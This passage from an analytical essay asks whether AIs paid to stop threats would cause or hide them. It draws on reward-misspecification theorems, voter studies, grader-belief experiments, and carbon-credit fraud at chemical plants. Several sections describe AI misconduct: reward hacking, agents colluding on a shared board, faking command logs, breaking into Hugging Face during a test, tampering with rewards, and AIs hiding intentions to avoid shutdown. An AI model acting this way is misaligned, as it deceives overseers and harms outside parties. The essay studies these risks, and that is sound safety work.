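The bicycle experiment rewarded progress, which matters only because it leads to the goal. Rescues are also a means, since people want them in order to stay alive and well. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses chess to explain the difference between means and ends. A player protects the queen only because that helps to win, so a correct reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, however promising. Outside games, people rarely know how to specify a reward for the end alone, and they tend to reward the means as well.

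*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which a small amount of this leads to the worst possible result, even though it steers the agent towards things a sensible person would do anyway. The example also has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the true reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and reaches an intermediate state, which the paper calls the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay, or move to the end state, where it receives a large reward $M$ and then returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and its average reward is $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$ per step.

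Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $M$ is 100, so the best policy earns about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of $M/20 = 5$ instead of −1, because reaching it is a good sign. An agent that stays there collects 5 at every step. An agent that moves on collects 105 each time round, but spends about 100 steps in the common state before its next chance, so it averages only about 1.03 per step. An agent that maximizes the designer's reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest that any policy can earn. Any reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state, which is less than 1% of the reward for the end, would keep the agent there.

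Their theorem makes "a small amount" precise. The *value* of a state, $V_*$, is the reward that an agent following the best policy can expect after reaching it, measured relative to the long-run average. A designer's reward $\hat r$ mixes up means and ends to the degree $\beta$ if, after rescaling by a positive constant $c$ and a shift $k$,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\beta$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. However small $\beta$ is, the agent with the best score gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof in the extended version (2025) gives sufficient sizes. There Marklund and colleagues take $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, so for a mixture of 10% it is enough that $\epsilon$ is below 1/30 and $M$ above 900.

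Such a mixture can also arise when a reward is learned rather than written by hand. Developers often show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward to the answers. The usual fitting method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but they also judge what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues compare this to watching Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and an assistant can't tell which from her choice alone. They prove that if people compare single moves and choose partly by what they expect to follow, the fitted reward equals the value of each state up to a constant, which is the maximum degree of mixing. In their three-state example, the agent then gets stuck even when $M$ is only slightly above 1, provided $\epsilon$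 is small.

A rescue bonus could arise the same way. Reviewers who compare records that begin with an outbreak will rightly prefer the ones in which the AI contains it. A reward fitted to those choices may then give credit for containment itself, unless the reviewers also see enough records with no outbreak.

Video games provide some evidence of the trap. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key needed to finish the level. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that Ibarz and others trained in 2018 on a reward fitted to human judgments. It climbed the ladder and stayed at the top because it could keep collecting a high fitted reward there.

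The theorem doesn't apply directly to paying for rescues. Marklund and colleagues claim it only for their own example, and they expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for real systems. They think the trap needs an end the agent can reach only rarely and a means it can reach often. But the world is usually safe, and the AI in the outbreak model could stay in Quiet most of the time. It leaves because it earns nothing there. In both cases, the agent is rewarded for a step that is useful only in the right circumstances, and it can repeat that step without getting closer to what people wanted.

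Their example of an AI therapist is closer to a neglected threat. The therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check locks over and over. In one standard treatment, the patient faces whatever triggers the urge and holds out for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI's reward has come to favour these short successes, the AI loses future reward when a patient recovers, since a healthy patient needs no therapist. It earns the most reward by having the patient hold out for a minute again and again and never go further. A provider who noticed this could correct the reward, but Marklund and colleagues warn that the AI might then settle on another intermediate step that also needs correcting.

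## Would an AI be given such a reward, and would it pursue it?

The outbreak AI in the model gets a reward of 1 for every rescue and has no other goal. Premise 1 of the argument is that a real overseer would offer such a reward, and premise 2 is that a real AI would pursue it. Either premise could be false. The best evidence on premise 1 comes from elections, and the best evidence on premise 2 comes from AI systems doing other jobs.

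### Voters and disaster relief

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured which kinds of disaster spending American voters reward. Relief spending deals with the damage after a disaster, for instance by compensating farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending pays for things like flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. They matched county results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in the three years before each election, and estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote share of the president's party. They adjusted for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties and the national mood each year.

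Relief won votes and preparedness didn't. The spending measure was the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, and its coefficient for relief was 0.454. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person therefore gained the president's party about

$$0.454 \times (\ln 11 - \ln 2) \approx 0.77$$

percentage points, which works out at roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. For preparedness, the estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet preparedness was an excellent buy. A dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

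Voters who behave like this are giving a rescue bonus, and a government that wants their votes has a reason to neglect threats. But underspending on flood control is very different from wanting a flood, and part of the result may have little to do with rescue. Healy and Malhotra compared payments to individuals with collective relief, such as clearing debris, and found that only the payments to individuals won votes. Some voters may have been grateful for a cheque, and an overseer who scores an outbreak AI doesn't get one.

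Other political scientists doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report large national surveys of Americans, one of them with 2,932 adults. Large majorities wanted more spending on prevention even when it meant giving something else up. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded candidates more for it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other ballot measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear much less about prevention than about relief because relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. Politicians may make this worse. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, and legislators who believe that have little reason to publicise their preventive work.

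If Gilens and colleagues are right, an overseer could value prevention as highly as it deserves and still end up paying mostly for rescues, because rescues are what reach the record. Among the possible explanations for their own result, Healy and Malhotra list the fact that nobody can observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation. The same is true of an outbreak that the AI ends in March with one telephone call. (The complaint is familiar in companies too. Repenning and Sterman called a 2001 article on process improvement *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*.)

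### How a crude reward gets in

A competent developer probably wouldn't deliberately write a reward that pays off for each outbreak an AI stops. Textbooks have warned since 1995 about the cleaning agent that brings in its own dirt to clean up, and anyone who designs rewards for a living has probably met some version of this problem.

But competent developers also choose bad measures that look fine to them. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, the boat-racing game mentioned earlier. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress around it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write that the team assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared.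 It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. The team had used the game's own score, which works well enough for people because most of them want to finish the race anyway.

A developer can also add a rescue bonus without intending to. For example, if human reviewers mostly see records that begin with an outbreak, and prefer the ones in which the AI contains it, the reward that the developer fits to their ratings may give credit for containment.

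An AI can also be given such a reward through a performance measure that it sees while it works. In *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) studied language models that repeatedly get feedback on their output and try to improve it. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets and revised them over several rounds to get more engagement. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic. This happened without any further training, and even when GPT-4 was instructed to avoid toxic tweets. A health agency would create the same kind of loop if it showed its AI a running count of outbreaks contained and asked it to do better next quarter. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the experiment is better evidence that such loops exist than of how a current model would behave in one.

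The last way an AI might be given such a reward is through a promised payment. If a government adopted Forethought's proposal to pay AIs for their service, and the service was guarding against outbreaks, someone would have to decide what to count when setting the payment. That person might be a procurement officer who doesn't know about the cleaning agent.

Premise 1 is therefore easy to avoid in its literal form but fairly easy to satisfy by accident. It also doesn't cover what the AI does with such a reward.

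### Goal or habit

People who study AI disagree about whether a system trained on reward comes to want it. Those who think it does argue that training makes whatever led to high reward more likely. If the tasks vary a lot, no fixed habit will score well on all of them, but an agent that works out how each task is scored and aims for that score can. They expect training to favour such an agent over a bundle of habits, and the agent to plan for reward once it is capable enough to plan.

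Alex Turner argues the opposite in his post *Reward is not the optimization target*. On this view, the training procedure uses reward to adjust the agent, but the agent need never think about reward. It ends up with habits and preferences that happened to go along with reward during training. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin to the end of the level is an example. So is a language model that has learned to mark every difficult software test as "skip" without thinking about scoring.

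Optimists about language models have another reason to doubt premise 2. The cleaning agent of 1995 had no information about why people want clean floors, but a modern model told to "protect the city from outbreaks" recognizes that the city doesn't want extra ones. Perhaps it will therefore do what the instruction means.

These views make different predictions about an AI rewarded for stopping outbreaks. Suppose it has only ever made honest rescues and then gains access to a laboratory. If reward is its goal, it will consider starting an outbreak the first time it expects that to increase its reward, and it will lose interest in doing so if the agency guarantees the bonus. If it acts from habit, it will keep making honest rescues despite having access to the laboratory. If understanding the instruction is enough, neither the reward-seeking AI nor the habitual one will start an outbreak.

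Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find several similar motives at least as plausible. For example, an AI could pursue a high score only to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Premise 2 covers such an AI, because it still chooses its actions for their effect on the reward. But it might behave very differently once a high score no longer helped it do this.

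Asking the AI about its motives may not help much. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* studies a model that had not yet gone through its main alignment training. According to its discussion of honesty tests, almost any question that touched on reward led the model to reason at length about what the environment was really for and what the testers would want it to think they wanted. That reasoning would support nearly any interpretation.

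### Cheating with and without understanding

The older examples fit the habit view well. The CoastRunners agent had to be able to steer, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it knew what a race was. An agent can even learn to blind an overseer in this way. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong proposed a small test in which a robot on a grid of 35 squares pushes blocks towards a hole. The robot earns a point for each block that goes in, but a camera monitors the bottom row and ends the run as soon as it detects a block going into the hole. If the robot first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can then push several into the hole. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a working version, in which a block in the hole earned a point 80% of the time. Within 3,000 actions the agent seemed to have learned to push a block into the hole, and by 30,000 it seemed to push one into the bottom row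 first.

The page uses "seemed" because it was hard to tell what the agent had learned. The camera also worked as an off switch here and had no part in counting points. Still, as the page points out, a very simple learner with no model of its surroundings could find the trick, given enough random attempts. An agent can therefore hide things from an overseer without having any idea of what an overseer is.

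METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, read the *chain of thought* of models during its tests, which is the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that models cheated, which is known as reward hacking, even though they were aware that users didn't want this. This conflicts with the hope that an AI will follow its instructions if it understands them.

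Instructions can still have an effect, though. Pan also tested agents on text adventures in which some achievements require harming people. Agents trained to maximise reward behaved less morally than agents that picked their actions at random. But in one game, a language model saw that it could earn an achievement by killing a character and chose not to, because it was instructed to behave ethically. Such a model has understood both the reward and the instruction, and which one it acts on presumably depends on its training.

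### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model pursues reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the reward change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one example, they asked a model for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained what looked like a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

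For the measurement, they trained the beliefs into the model instead of using prompts like this, since a model may suspect that a hint in its prompt is a trick. The training used made-up documents written to look like academic papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy of a model read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the longer for-loops. A second copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs.

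Write $f$ for one of the two styles, $G_f$ for the belief that the grader prefers it, and $D_{\neg f}$ for the belief that the other authority prefers the opposite. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's programs use style $f$ instead of the opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The opposing authority is there to rule out duller explanations. A model that had only read that graders like comprehensions might use them because it supposed that users like them too, or because it had just read so much about them.

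Højmark and colleagues ran the test on several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different points during training. The gap grew as training progressed. When the documents set two other authorities against each other and left out the grader, the gap stayed near zero at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more obedient.

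The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's freely downloadable model, to cheat on its tasks. The gap was 86 points for the cheating version and 33 for the ordinary one. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller effect, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

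Coding style is harmless, so the experiments also tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, whereas this belief made little difference to the early checkpoint. Of the behaviors tested, falsifying reports is the closest to concealing a catastrophe. An outbreak AI with the late checkpoint's tendency would report its failures while it believed that honest reports were rewarded, and might stop when it learned that months with no reported outbreaks were rewarded more.

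This is good evidence for premise 2 because it shows cause and effect. When the researchers changed only the model's belief about reward, its behaviour changed to match. But the evidence comes from a capability-focused training run with no safety training, so it doesn't show how strongly a released model pursues reward. Højmark and colleagues also stress that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur without each other. The model that skips every hard test hacks its reward out of habit, while a reward-seeker may behave impeccably as long as good behaviour is rewarded. They worry that punishing a reward-seeker for bad behaviour might only teach it what its graders are now checking.

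### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents went to great lengths for a test score. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as comparable in scale. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specific weakness in a program and bring back a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. It had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do.

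Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident counts 198 tasks that no model has ever solved.

The trouble had started in training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. By the end of the month they were using the store as a message board, and some had used what they learned there to reach the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store this way. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

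The next day an agent with an impossible task started a new board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened on it. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them six days on its premises, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. (They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the report.)

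More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it. According to Greenblatt's (2026) shorter account of the investigation, the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked on every task. They worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so an agent could write down the right flag without breaking into anything.

As far as the investigators know, a stolen flag would have been enough, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days trying to make a stolen flag look legitimately obtained. They built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, tried to learn how the scorer worked, and developed ways to fake the record of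 their own commands. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], gave the others hundreds of assignments.

Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to notice and fail them. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might produce information for everyone else. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One recruiter told a poisoned agent that it had "NO scoring value loss" to fear and could save hundreds of others.

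On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the next day agents had got into the company's servers, and hundreds of them had stopped their other work to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part, and the total reached about 700. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended and they had found little that helped with the scorer. Hugging Face cut off their remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and concluded the next day that its own agents were probably responsible.

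#### What the agents were after

The two reports give different motives. OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online, and treats the break-in as an attempt to get them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their task had no solution, so an answer key would have been of little use. Greenblatt found that agents most often said they joined to learn about the scorer so they could trick it or tamper with it, though some mentioned solutions or shared credentials. The investigators' account seems better supported, because they read the agents' reasoning closely and explain why stolen answers would not have helped.

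On either account, the agents understood what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Much of this looks like pursuit of reward. The agents aimed at the score, formed a false theory of how the scorer worked, and acted on it for days. An agent acting purely on habit would have had no reason to disguise a flag that was already correct. The agents also used methods that no training run could have taught them step by step.

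The habit view can also explain much of this. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found that agents had been rewarded for cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the stored original, copied it, and received a positive reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for setting it, so it took full control of its machine and changed the time directly. Behaviour like this became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also found that agents had learned in training to work together through improvised channels. By July, training had reinforced probing the system when a task wouldn't work and asking other agents for help. The habit view also fits the finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had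 solved.

The volunteers' behavior is the oddest part, because an agent that cared only about its own score would not wreck its task to help strangers. Recruiters tended to pick agents with little left to lose, which made the sacrifices smaller but didn't give those agents a selfish reason to make them. The agents seem to have learned to want more than their own reward, including one another's success. This is little comfort to an overseer, since it means that a hundred outbreak AIs might help one of the group earn a bonus.

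OpenAI's follow-up experiments suggest that the tendency also depends on the setting. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that customers get, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. We can't tell from the drop alone whether the models used the instructions to understand what people wanted or to infer what a grader was likely to punish, and either may be the explanation.

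At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked command results. The faked results that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. According to their stated reasoning, the agents tampered to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts it gave the investigators. Whether or not those logs were affected, the agents tried to change the record they believed their score depended on, and an AI paid for avoiding incidents would have to do the same to hide an outbreak.

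METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This incident gives considerable support to a modest version of premise 2, that capable agents sometimes do serious harm for the sake of a score, knowing that nobody wants them to. But it doesn't show that reward is their settled goal.

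The agents created a real danger by breaking into Hugging Face, but they did it in pursuit of a score, not to earn a reward for driving the intruders out. OpenAI wasn't rewarding them for protecting Hugging Face, and they would have gained nothing by ending the danger.

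## Would causing or hiding a danger be the best way to earn the reward?

Manufacturing a threat would be only one of many ways for an AI to misbehave for a reward. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident switched methods when another looked more useful. Premise 3 of the argument is that the AI can cause, fake or hide threats, and premise 4 is that doing so earns it more than honest work or any other way of getting the reward.

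### Starting a danger and stopping it

To profit from a manufactured threat, an AI needs a way to start the threat, good reason to think it can end it, and a gain that outweighs the drawbacks and the risk. The grid AI's job gives it the first two, because a system that can disconnect a line can usually reconnect it.

The outbreak AI is in a much worse position, because a disease is easier to release than to stop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that secretly prepares a contagious virus and then releases it. Even with help from friendly AIs, people would need months or years to produce a vaccine, because clinical trials and manufacturing are slow. An AI that started such an outbreak to earn a bonus would face the same delays. If its rescues worked only half the time, a disaster penalty just over the size of the bonus would deter it in the three-state model.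 For an AI that succeeds 99% of the time, the penalty would have to be about 99 times the bonus.

An AI that creates a danger can choose one it already knows how to stop. It can start an outbreak of a disease for which a vaccine is already stockpiled, or plant a software bug after writing the patch. Its success rate on threats it creates could therefore be much higher than on natural ones. In that case, an overseer who sets the penalty from its record on natural threats would set it too low.

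A weak AI can't manufacture a threat, and a very powerful one may be able to simply take whatever the overseer would have paid it. Manufacturing a threat makes more sense for an AI between these extremes, which can operate a laboratory or a substation but can't safely seize the payment system or the organisation behind it. Access matters as much as skill, so a brilliant AI that controls the grid but can't get into the payment system is still in this range.

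### What greater capability does to a bad objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more generally that a badly specified reward becomes dangerous when the AI is capable. They call a reward *consequentialist* if it depends only on what happens and not on how the AI brought it about. A rescue bonus and no-incident pay are both consequentialist. Such rewards are attractive because a designer can ask for a cancer cure without knowing how to find one, but the AI may find a method that nobody would have allowed.

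Marklund and colleagues compare an AI that knows nothing about the world or people's wishes with one that understands the world but pursues a random goal. The first does very little, good or bad. For example, a robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and stays there. The second would rearrange the world to suit its goal. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

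Their main theorem concerns how much the stated reward must reveal about what people really want if a fully capable AI is to stay above the threshold. Let $v$ be the threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Let $q$ be the average value that the AI would produce with a random goal, plus half the standard deviation. Let $p$ be the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. Then the stated reward must carry at least

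$$\frac{1}{p}\left[\,v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\,\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. The bracket grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ is there because the outcome that the designer likes best may turn out to be impossible, so the reward has to identify enough good alternatives for the AI to find one it can reach.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an AI that maintains a power grid's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes. No designer could supply that much information. But the bracket measures how hard it is to pick out a *safe* outcome, which can be far easier than describing one in full. If $q$ is 0.01 and $v$ is 0.5, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. With a million alternatives, the bound is roughly 290 kilobytes, less than a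 typical photograph. This is only a lower bound, so a small figure doesn't prove that the job is easy. For the bracket itself to reach a terabyte, $q$ would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Such a small $q$ may not be absurd if an outcome is a complete record of everything the AI will ever observe, since almost all such records would be noise. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what counts as an outcome.

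The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an AI that learns an outbreak in Lyon is bad can infer nothing about an outbreak in Marseille. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. They argue that the amount of information required would probably still be enormous. Real systems do generalise between such groups to some extent, a case the researchers leave to future work.

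The theorem supports part of premise 4. If its assumptions hold, a sufficiently capable AI won't earn the most reward through honest work. But the theorem doesn't identify what would earn the most, and a manufactured outbreak is only one of a vast number of candidates. The paper's example is closer to hiding a danger. A grid AI scored on the number of outages notices that most are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. It loosens the limits, so the count falls while the risk of a huge blackout rises, and it alters the simulator so that its software still passes the safety tests. An overseer could forbid this trick, just as they could forbid manufactured outbreaks. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any failure they have identified, but say there are too many to list in advance.

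The theorem also doesn't cover an overseer who keeps correcting a hired AI's reward, because it assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the AI learns about its environment. It doesn't settle what happens when a developer stops training and deploys the system with its parameters frozen, which is how most current systems work.

A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the designer can supply, an AI given some combination of stated reward and restraint will do better than one that knows nothing. Restraint here means keeping the AI's behaviour close to what it would do without any information. The result doesn't show how to find the right reward or degree of restraint, and an AI restrained enough to be safe may not be able to contain a pandemic.

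### Faking the threat, or taking the money

The most obvious objection to premise 4 is that feigning a threat is easier than creating a real one. The AI doesn't need a pathogen and nobody has to fall ill, so nothing can get out of control. In the three-state model, feigning a threat was worth 50 and provoking one only 33, as long as nobody checked.

Checks can reverse this order. Count the reward for one scheme in units of the bonus. A rescue of a manufactured threat succeeds with probability $s$, the overseer exposes the scheme with probability $d_m$ and then withholds the bonus and charges a fine $F$, a failed rescue costs $K$, and the effort costs $c_m$. For a feigned threat, the probability of exposure is $d_f$ and the effort costs $c_f$. The expected rewards are

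$$M = s(1-d_m) - (1-s)K - d_m F - c_m, \qquad N = (1-d_f) - d_f F - c_f.$$

Suppose that $s$ is 0.99, $F$ is 10 and $K$ is 0, and that the overseer traces 1% of manufactured threats to the AI. Suppose also that effort reduces the AI's payoff by 0.05 for a real threat and 0.01 for a false one. Then $M$ is about 0.83 and $N$ is $0.99 - 11d_f$, so causing a real threat earns the AI more than faking one once the overseer exposes more than about 1.5% of false alarms. If $K$, the penalty for disaster, is 50 instead, $M$ drops to 0.33 and that threshold rises to 6%. A penalty for disaster therefore gives the AI more reason to fake threats, and inspections that only check whether a threat was real give it more reason to cause one.

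Tampering with the reward seems to take even less effort. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* relies on a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (Cohen also co-wrote the paper). Reinforcement learning theory puts the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, but in practice the reward is a number in a computer's memory, and the AI may be able to act on that computer as it would on anything else. Under what the paper calls mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward is to take control of the mechanism and set the reward to its maximum at every step, which would earn more than a bonus every two weeks. An AI that understood how it was trained could reach this conclusion without ever having tampered, because a high number appeared in memory each time it did well.

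People would switch off an AI that they caught causing or hiding a danger. The paper therefore predicts that a capable AI would hide its intentions by behaving well until it could stop them. Such an AI might not care about its bonus, but it could still stage a rescue to win trust or wider powers.

The objection is a good one for very capable AIs, but it assumes that the AI can reach the reward. If the reward is a contract renewal, a committee has to decide to grant it. If the reward was a training signal and training is over, there may be no number left to change. The paper argues that a trained agent keeps acting for rewards it expects even when they never arrive, so it is unclear whether such an agent would look for the place in memory where the reward is stored or repeat what earned reward in training. An AI paid in money has another reason to prefer a staged rescue to theft, because the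 overseer will try to recover stolen money but hands over a bonus willingly.

The evidence so far favours the objection. The paper cites experiments in which leading models managed weak forms of reward tampering in tests designed to allow it, and many of the Hugging Face agents tried to alter their own transcripts. Nobody has recorded an AI causing a catastrophe to earn a reward for stopping it.

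### Dangerous threats and plentiful ones

A catastrophe could also destroy the AI or the people who reward it. A reward-seeking AI therefore has good reason to avoid a nuclear war, which is a strong objection to the claim that it would cause or hide the most extreme dangers. The objection is much weaker for an outbreak in one town, which threatens neither the AI's data centre nor the health agency's budget. The AI would do best to choose threats large enough to earn a bonus and small enough to survive, and people would then depend on it to judge correctly which threats those are. An AI that is overconfident in this judgement could be more dangerous than one that knows its limits.

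Natural threats may also be so common that the AI has no need to add any. A security system that faces thousands of attempted break-ins a day gains little by arranging another. In the three-state model, if a threat arose naturally in half of all quiet weeks instead of one in a hundred, waiting would be worth about 25 and provoking would still be worth 33. A deduction of a quarter of a bonus per provocation would then be enough to make waiting the better choice. The objection is therefore strong for everyday dangers but weak for pandemics and other rare catastrophes. Even with plenty of natural threats, an AI could still gain by neglecting them.

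Causing a threat is the AI's best option when real threats are rare, the AI can start one that it can almost certainly stop, the overseer checks that a threat was real but not where it came from, and the payment is better protected than whatever the AI is guarding. The last two conditions are a problem because a careful overseer may create them. Locking down the payment system and sending inspectors to every reported outbreak are both sensible precautions, but they block the AI's easier options, taking the payment directly or reporting a fake outbreak, before they block causing a real one.

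Hiding a threat requires much less than causing one and staging a rescue. If the AI is paid when no incidents occur and it writes the incident reports itself, it may only have to leave something out. Tampering with the record is one way to hide a threat rather than a competing way to earn the reward.

### Factories that made gas in order to burn it

Chemical plants have met these conditions and behaved much as the argument implies they would. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), used in electrical equipment, also escapes as waste when factories make it. Both warm the climate thousands of times more than the same mass of carbon dioxide.

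Under the Kyoto Protocol's Joint Implementation scheme, a country could issue a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project kept out of the air, and then sell that credit to another country. Destroying these waste gases was very lucrative. The carbon-market specialist Lambert Schneider told Scientific American, in *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, that "you get thousands of credits for every tonne destroyed". If the credits are worth more than it costs to burn the gas, a plant can profit by making extra gas to burn.

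Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, describe four Russian plants on two sites that together received 54 million credits. Kollmuss and Schneider had compared the plants' monitoring data, before and after a rule change, with earlier levels of waste. Two of the three projects at first calculated their credits by a method with safeguards against deliberate overproduction. In June 2011, their revised monitoring plans dropped the safeguards, retroactive to January 2010. Generation of both waste gases jumped to unprecedented levels at those plants in the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. The third project never had safeguards, and its waste also rose well above historical levels when crediting began.

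Most of the increase came from a higher ratio of waste to product rather than from selling more refrigerant. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the ratio for SF6 at one plant reached 16.9%, compared with 2% historically. Kollmuss and colleagues estimated the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66–79% of all credits issued for the periods without safeguards.

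This before-and-after comparison has no control group and no testimony from the operators. But it is hard to think of another reason why waste would rise abruptly at all four plants just when it became profitable. A similar pattern had already appeared under the Clean Development Mechanism, the parallel scheme for projects in developing countries. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants in that scheme produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits. A later study by the research institute RFF, reported in Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, disputes the overall damage. It found that some plants got too few credits, which may have cancelled out the excess at others. It doesn't dispute that plants responded to the incentive, and it reports that some increased production while the scheme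 was setting their baselines.

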